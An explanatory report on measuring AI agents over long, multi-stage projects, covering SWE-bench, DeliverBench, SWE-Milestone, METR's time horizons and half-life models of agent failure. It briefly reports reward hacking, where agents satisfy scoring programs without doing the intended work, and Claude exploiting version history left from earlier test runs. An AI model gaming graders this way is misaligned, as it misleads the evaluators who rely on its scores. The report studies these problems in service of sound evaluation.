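# Evaluating AI performance over long multi-stage projects

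## How AI agents are tested on single tasks, and what a project adds

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in repeated steps. It might open a file, run a program, read the error message and try something else, continuing until it ends the attempt or runs out of budget. Researchers and AI companies measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Most benchmarks use isolated tasks, meaning that the agent starts each task from a clean, prepared state, a grader scores the result, and the evaluator wipes everything before the next task.

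A project is work with several stages, in which later stages use the results of earlier ones. Examples include auditing a company, refinancing a loan, and keeping a piece of software up to date for a year. People increasingly give such work to AI agents, and much of the research on measuring how well agents do it dates from 2026.

### One isolated task, step by step

SWE-bench is the best-known example from software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss its faults. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for 12 popular Python packages. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (typically a bug report or feature request), and that also changed the package's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each change and dropped any pull request for which no test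 went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One of the tasks, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue complains that Django's login code queries the database even when it has no username to look up. The maintainers fixed this by adding two lines, which make the function return early if the username or the password is missing. A test of an agent on a task like this goes as follows:

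1. The evaluator restores the repository (the folder of code, with its history) to the version just before the real fix. This is the snapshot.
2. The agent receives the snapshot and the text of the issue. It does not see the tests.
3. The agent edits the code. Its edits become a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
4. The evaluator restores the snapshot again, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests.
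5. The agent passes only if every test in two groups passes: the tests that the real fix turned from failing to passing, and the tests that passed both before and after it. The second group catches regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and no longer work after it. There is no partial credit.
6. The evaluator deletes the agent's changes and restores the snapshot for the next task.

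The fixes in SWE-bench are small compared with the codebases. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average real fix edits 33 lines in one or two files. In the median task, the fix changes about 15 lines in a single function and has to make one failing test pass while 51 others keep passing.

In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues did not use agents at all. A text-search program picked some files, and the model wrote its patch from those in one go. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Today's evaluators put a scaffold around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model again after each step. The definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* count the model and the scaffold together as the agent, and the scaffold can matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing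 research results, and then 95% after Anthropic's staff repaired faults in the grading and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. (They changed both, so nobody can say how much of the gain belongs to which.)

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to finish. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves in one run. Results vary from run to run, so a pass@1 of 50% could describe an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks or one that solves each task half the time. An evaluator who runs each task only once cannot tell which.

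The reset in step 6 prevents one task from affecting another. Anthropic found in internal tests that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left over from earlier runs. Keeping runs independent makes scores easy to interpret and compare.

Testing a task in isolation does not guarantee a sound test. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers had reviewed, and it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting it on February 23, 2026, because many of its tests rejected correct solutions and every frontier model OpenAI examined had been trained on some of the problems or fixes. Its audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate cannot be applied to the other 362 problems,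 because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty. Even if the other 362 are all sound, about one in six of the 500 was faulty. The Django task illustrates the training problem. When GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of the issue, it wrote out the maintainers' fix, including the correct method and condition.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Part of the problem comes from taking tasks out of the projects they belong to. Issues and pull requests develop through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and the description, code and tests do not always match when a benchmark uses them as a separate task. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the original pull request fixed three issues in SymPy, a mathematics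 package. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

### What a project adds

In ordinary work nobody performs step 6. The agent's edits stay in the codebase, along with its notes, its half-finished files and any promises it has made to a client. This persistent state can help or hurt later work. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time, stopping at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit of 130.

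Persistent state alone does not make a project, because the stages of a project also depend on one another. Froger and colleagues strung together ordinary benchmark tasks, each of which an agent could solve without having done the others. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11 professional projects from real materials with the help of 13 experts in fields such as law, finance and drug safety. In one of them, a refinancing, the agent first examines a company's finances. Its findings shape the proposed loan terms, which go into a financial model that supports the talks with lenders. An error in the first stage can therefore appear in every later document, possibly without any inconsistency between them.

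Dependence in software is often less visible. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Milestone* that early decisions about how to build something constrain what comes later. An agent can also take a shortcut that makes the code harder to maintain, and an isolated test won't penalize it as long as the code passes today. Their benchmark has 98 milestones from seven real codebases, and the agent has to build each one on the code it wrote for the earlier ones.

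Requirements also change while a project is under way. Each project in DeliverBench has between 2 and 15 later releases of new material and client feedback. If a client corrects the amount of a payment, the agent has to find the schedule that feeds the calculations and change the amount there, not just mention the correction in a covering note.

The last difference, which is easy to miss, is that isolated tests reset the code between tasks. If an agent makes a mess of one Django task, the next one still starts from code that Django's maintainers wrote, as if a competent human had repaired the mess. Liu and colleagues remove this help. When a stage goes badly, the agent carries on with its own bad files. Simulated clients may comment on the work, and the agent is free to go back and fix it, but it has to make the repairs itself.

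An agent has continuous responsibility when its state persists, later stages depend on earlier ones, requirements can change along the way, and nobody else resets the work or repairs the agent's mistakes. Existing benchmarks meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Test | What carries over | Do later tasks need earlier results? | What changes along the way? | Who repairs mistakes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
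| SWE-bench | Nothing | No | Nothing | The reset |
| SWE-Bench Pro in one continuous session | Conversation and home directory | No | Nothing within a task | The reset, for the code |
| SWE-Milestone | The codebase | Yes | New milestones arrive | Only the agent |
| DeliverBench | Session and files | Yes | New materials and client feedback arrive | Only the agent |

A task's size alone does not move it down this table. Some benchmarks require an agent to write an entire codebase of thousands of lines, but Deng and colleagues still class these tasks as isolated because each one starts from scratch and no later task depends on what the agent builds.

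### What "long" can mean

Researchers often call projects "long-horizon" work, and the word hides several different quantities. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, list five things that "long" can refer to:

- the minimum number of effective actions that the task requires
- the number of stages that a grader can check separately
- the depth of the chain of stages that depend on one another
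- how long the agent's run lasts
- how much of the earlier history the model has in view

These tend to rise together in real work, but one can be high while another is low. An agent that keeps retrying a failed command has a long run on a short task. A single command can modify hundreds of files. The search for one bug may take many turns but add only one stage of work.

The second and third quantities, number of stages and dependency depth, matter most for distinguishing a project from a collection of separate tasks. The number of stages is how many required stages a benchmark checks separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain in which each stage needs the one before. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renames in a codebase with a migration that changes the layout of a database, then the code that stores data in it, then the interface through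 which other programs request the data, and finally the client program that uses that interface. The renames have a hundred stages and a depth of one, while the migration has four stages and a depth of four. A mistake in one rename doesn't make the next one harder, but a wrong choice in the database layout affects every later stage of the migration.

Both numbers depend on where the designer divides one stage from the next. Splitting the storage step in two, for example, gives the migration five stages and a depth of five. Comparisons of depth between benchmarks are therefore rough. Independent stages can also affect one another during a run. An agent that does all hundred renames in one session fills its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, with the record of the earlier ones.

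Another way to measure a task's length is by how long it takes a person. This measure underlies the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Two tasks that each take a skilled person a day can still differ widely in structure, both in the number of stages and in depth.

### Whether an agent is ready, and why it fails

Peng and colleagues also distinguish deployment tests from diagnostic tests. A deployment test measures whether the whole system succeeds under realistic conditions, including the budget, tools and interruptions expected in use. Evaluators use a diagnostic test to find out why the system fails, so they need to be able to restart a stage from a saved state and change one thing while holding everything else constant.

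Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. If the repairs do not affect each other, it should complete all four in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of its runs. If it completes all four in only 10% of runs, that figure is what a manager needs to decide whether to use the agent, but a researcher wants to explain the gap between 41% and 10%. Peng and colleagues call the logarithmic form of this gap the horizon residual. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, the long record of past work may have distracted the model, or the model may have lost track of the goal, and the 10% success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

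DeliverBench is mainly a deployment test. The best of the seven systems that Liu and colleagues tried, built on Claude Opus 5, scored 65.0 out of 100 on the final packages and reached the 90-point pass mark on half of the individual subtasks. All seven scored lower on the final packages than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. These results should concern a firm thinking of handing over a due diligence project to AI. The benchmark is less useful for explaining the drop, because the final grading adds requirements, such as agreement between files and completeness of the whole package, that may account for some of it.

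SWE-Milestone gets closer to a diagnosis because agents attempt its milestones both separately and in a continuous sequence. Deng and colleagues report scores above 80% for the separate attempts, but the highest score for the sequence was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have expected a much better agent. It might be possible to predict the second figure from the first by accounting for the number of stages and how they depend on each other. But managing accumulated work may be partly a separate ability, in which case two agents with equal scores on isolated tasks could perform very differently on a whole project.

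## Measuring task length in human working time

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 20, 2026) puts the 50% horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Because of how METR arrives at this number, it doesn't mean that a company could now leave an agent in charge of a project for half a week.

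### How METR computes a horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has since added tasks and changed its software, but the steps are much the same:

1. Collect tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170. In 66 of them a person makes a single decision in 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from a benchmark named RE-Bench. A program scores every task.
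2. Time people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. Failed attempts don't enter the average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.
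3. Run the agent. METR picks a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, then launches six runs on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work, and change the scores if necessary.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
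5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The point where it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve. If p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR's standard method estimates both numbers separately for each agent and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks (such as building crosswords of various sizes).

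Suppose an agent makes ten runs at each of five task lengths, with the invented results below. The best-fitting curve has α ≈ 3.6 and β ≈ 0.6.

| Human time | Successful runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1 of 10 | 8% |

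At 50% the odds are even, so the left side of the formula is zero and log₂(t) = 3.6 / 0.6 = 6. The 50% horizon is therefore 2⁶ = 64 minutes. At 80% the left side is ln(4), or about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (3.6 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 3.7 and the horizon is about 13 minutes. This agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for real models. If it still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over five hours.

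The formula describes how success falls as tasks get longer but doesn't explain why. One proposed explanation is a constant chance of failure for each unit of work. The formula also doesn't show how a 50% success rate is spread across individual tasks. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When such an agent fails a two-hour task, running it again often won't produce a success.

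METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although that would be closer to the reliability most people want from an agent in charge of something. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 models released since 2019. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. They projected that if the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

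The measure has changed twice since then.

| Version | Tasks | Highest horizon reported | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 170 | About 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024 |
| November 2026 | New, longer tasks | Up to 27 hours (public models) | About 3.6 months |

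METR's second version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes when a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), cited it in early January, and it was half an hour longer by the end of the month. Most of these changes came from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, and they generally stayed within METR's wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new range ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

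METR also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the others were estimates. The upper end of the scale, which matters most for current models, therefore had the least human data.

The tasks then became too easy for the newest models. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, an evaluator needs enough tasks that the agent fails. METR called its expanded set "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It gave the example of a curve-fitting mistake whose correction had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements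 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with the November tasks, which are longer and harder but still have answers that can be checked. Using these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours amounts to five doublings in 20 months. Had the 2025 trend of doubling every seven months continued, the best models would have reached only about six hours. The comparison is rough because the 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different tasks, but no adjustment for this seems likely to bring 27 hours down to six.

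It is less clear whether growth is still speeding up. The new doubling time of about 110 days falls between the two that METR calculated in January, which differed only in whether the trend line started in 2023 or 2024.

### Tasks that a program can't score

A program can check the result of every task used to measure the time horizon, but much of the work in a project can't be checked this way, such as deciding what to do next or whether a draft is good enough to build on. METR's November study included some tasks that call for this kind of judgment.

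Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes tests of AI models. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on evaluation design as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

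These two results are hard to reconcile unless METR's standard is lower than "useful to METR". Both indicate that models have improved and that METR's staff would not yet use the designs. On coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

No one has measured a horizon in hours for work like designing evaluations. Matt Putz, who contributed to the November study, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Each result depends on an expert's opinion, so there are far fewer data points, and the experts may disagree.

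METR had already been using open-ended tests alongside its timed tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran a few tests itself, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a benchmark of conceptual argument.

### Is an hour always an hour?

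METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. Here the tasks are the questions and the AIs are the students. Their simpler model replaces log₂(t) in METR's formula with f(log₂(t)), where f is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They required only that the curve never fall as tasks get longer and that it be the same for every AI. Their fuller model also lets an individual task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and lets similar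 tasks share some of that difference.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task's length barely predicts how hard an AI will find it. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

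To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Both of their models predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three sets of curves nearly coincide.

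The flat stretch mostly changes how to read the early part of METR's chart. It also matters for longer tasks, which may not follow the straight line. In a flat stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed the older tasks, which go up to 30 hours, so their work can't show whether the new November tasks contain another flat stretch.

They also computed an ability score for each AI without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are off.

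Length is far from a complete measure of difficulty. If the chance of success depended only on the AI and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Particular agents are especially good or bad at particular tasks, as in the GPT-5 example.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when only a few people have finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong author, recalculated the horizons without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would all shift by a factor of 2.3 in one direction or the other if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ from one another.

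An error that scales all the human times equally doesn't change the growth trend. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon in 2025 and 2026 would be twice as long as it should be, and the growth rate would stay the same. But estimates of what an agent can do today would be off by that factor too. If the 27-hour figure were off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

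Leaving out failed attempts biases METR's time horizons downward. In the original study, the people METR hired succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer sets of tasks. Those who succeed are probably faster than average, so their times make the tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

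METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because only METR has the data.

Even a reliable estimate of past growth does not establish how fast growth will be in future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that it fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola in March 2025, and that there has been no sign of a slowdown. That is a fair reason to use the trend as a summary, but a weaker reason to extend it by several years, since METR's own seven-month trend was out of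 date in less than two years. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, which is a reason for caution about the five-hour figure above.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

The most common criticism concerns the tasks. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so they are a poor basis for concluding that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart, often with that implication. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that any benchmark that must be scored mechanically as success or failure will favor clear-cut work. Naam also points to much shorter horizons in data from inside OpenAI and Google, though the long horizons in that comparison are extrapolated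 from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR.

METR accepts much of this and has produced some of the best evidence for it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task and whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

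METR's main reply is that messiness affects how well models perform more than how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a tidier and a messier group and found that models improved at similar rates on both, with no plateau on the messier tasks. They acknowledged that progress could still be meaningfully slower across the full range of a software engineer's work, since the messier tasks were only somewhat closer to that work than the tidier ones.

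The reply is reasonable, but it helps forecasters more than managers. If agents are worse at messy work by a constant factor but improve at the same rate, they will reach any given level later, and a forecaster can allow for the delay. A manager deciding now whether to hand over a project needs to know how large the factor is, and METR's horizon doesn't include it.

Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes.

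In some fields, human time may not be a useful scale. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian recount. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether a model could do it. METR would have expected price to follow the hours of work involved, and said it could not explain this result.

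Some critics think the whole concept is wrong. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that nobody would explain the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt by the length of the tasks they could complete, and doubts that this measure captures what makes an agent capable. METR makes a more modest claim, describing the horizon as a measure of task difficulty in units of human time. That claim holds up on software tasks, where human time predicts AI success well overall.

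### What a 27-hour horizon means for a project

The 27 hours are human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent's run may be much shorter.

METR's task times also come from people who know little about the particular project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. A maintainer remembers the software's past bugs and can guess where a new one comes from. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference by having outside contractors repeat a small number of code changes that METR needed for its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, 27 contractor hours would be between one and a half and five and a half hours for somebody who already knew the project. The ratio comes from a few coding jobs and might be smaller for longer tasks, because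 a contractor has time to learn. But a company considering an agent for an existing project would usually compare it with employees who know the work.

A METR task can involve a long chain of dependent steps. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. It describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. To succeed, an agent has to build on its earlier work and recover from its mistakes throughout the run. In that respect, a long time horizon is better evidence of how an agent would handle a project than a high score on short, separate repairs, but it doesn't measure how long the chain of dependent steps is.

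METR leaves out everything before and after the task. In one of its eight-hour tasks, the agent has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 without losing any of the program's functions. The agent receives the working program and instructions that contain what it needs to know. It doesn't have to find out whether speed is the real problem, and nobody changes the request halfway through. When the run ends, the scoring program checks the speed and the functions, and the next task begins in a new environment. In an ordinary job, someone might ask a month later for the program to handle a new kind of trade, and the agent would have to add that to the code it wrote to pass the first test.

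## Predicting success on a whole project from success on its stages

The simplest way to predict how an agent will do on a project is to test it on each stage separately and multiply the success rates. Suppose a project has n stages, the agent has the same chance p of completing each one, the stages succeed or fail independently, and a single failure ruins the whole project. The chance of completing the project is then

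P = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An agent that completes 99% of stages would finish a 100-stage project only 37% of the time, because it has 100 chances to fail. This effect, called error compounding, occurs even if the stages are no harder than those in a shorter project.

Setting pⁿ equal to some level s and solving for n gives n = ln s / ln p. Rounded up, this is the number of stages at which success first falls below s.

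| Success per stage | Stages at which success falls below 80% | Stages at which success falls below 50% | Success over 50 stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 14 | 8% |
| 98% | 12 | 35 | 36% |
| 99% | 23 | 69 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 224 | 693 | 95% |

Raising the success rate on single stages from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score, but it lets an agent handle projects ten times as long. When the success rate per stage, p, is close to 1, the number of stages, n, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the failure rate doubles the number of stages.

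The same sensitivity makes the prediction imprecise. If an evaluator runs a stage 100 times and sees one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 94.5% to 99.97%. For a project of 50 such stages, the predicted success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 99%.

In controlled experiments, success falls in roughly this way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, reports a geometric decline as tasks get longer. The speed of the decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. It was steepest in the cipher family of tasks, where one wrong early edit invalidates every later step. A value of p from one kind of project may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

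### A half-life for agents

Nobody has divided METR's tasks into equal stages, but the same reasoning works with human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work (in human time), if it has succeeded so far, is the same throughout the task. If T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

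S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do a one-day task can't simply do two in a row.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The horizon for success rate p is ln(p) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon:

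- the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon
- the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it
- the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine divides the horizon by ten

If the hazard rate were constant, the 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report would imply an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal statistical test, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the model is right, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can make the whole attempt fail, and agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

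### The half-life against METR's figures

METR publishes 80% horizons as well as 50% horizons, which allows a check. The pair below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Ord. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on the model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The others come from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026, after METR corrected its curve fitting.

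| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 3.9 h | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 124 min | 90 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min |
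| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 5.6 h | 3.1 h |

The prediction is too long in every row, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. No single row is strong evidence, because METR's margins of error are wide. For four of the six newest models, the prediction falls within METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon. But the errors are all in the same direction, and the ratio of about 0.2 that Kwa and colleagues found is also below the 0.32 that a constant hazard implies.

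Part of the gap may come from METR's curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. For a 50% horizon of 9 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so the change removes most of the largest discrepancy in the table. Errors in the human times probably lower the 80% horizons too, perhaps by around 20%, though METR is very unsure of that figure.

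The series stops in spring 2026. As of October, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no 80% figure.

### Mixed difficulty

Even if each task had a constant hazard, METR's overall results would follow a half-life curve only if that hazard were the same for every task. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of easy tasks, on which its half-life is 10 hours, and hard tasks, on which its half-life is 1 hour. It would succeed on 50% of 2.6-hour tasks. A single half-life of 2.6 hours would put its 80% horizon at 50 minutes, but the real horizon would be 38 minutes. For 10-hour tasks, the single half-life would predict 7% success, but the agent would succeed 25% of the time, almost always on easy tasks. The hazard would seem to fall as tasks get longer only because hard tasks make up a shrinking share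 of the successes.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. The next round of analysis nevertheless read the curves as evidence about what happens during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, k was about 0.37. The 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon at k = 0.6 and 28% at k = 0.9. Every row of the table except Claude Opus 4.6 falls between those two percentages.

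Hamilton took this to mean that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people do so better. Ord was persuaded and withdrew the constant hazard rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't support that conclusion. A mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve as METR's fit whenever the fitted 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The seven newer models in the table all meet this condition. A mixture of tasks whose hazards rise from start to finish could also produce the same curve.

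Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether its hazard is constant. If it is, two one-hour runs expose the agent to the same total risk as one two-hour run at the same level of difficulty, so the horizon at which four runs in a row all succeed should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites fits by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model. Once differences between tasks are allowed for, the hazard therefore appears to rise during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton found.

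This result assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, a weakness that matters for any prediction built from stages. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous answer by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, the full 48 steps and the first 24 alone. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Three further experiments, including one with a model from another family, gave similar results. The repeated-run evidence for a rising hazard may therefore partly reflect long tasks being harder from the start.

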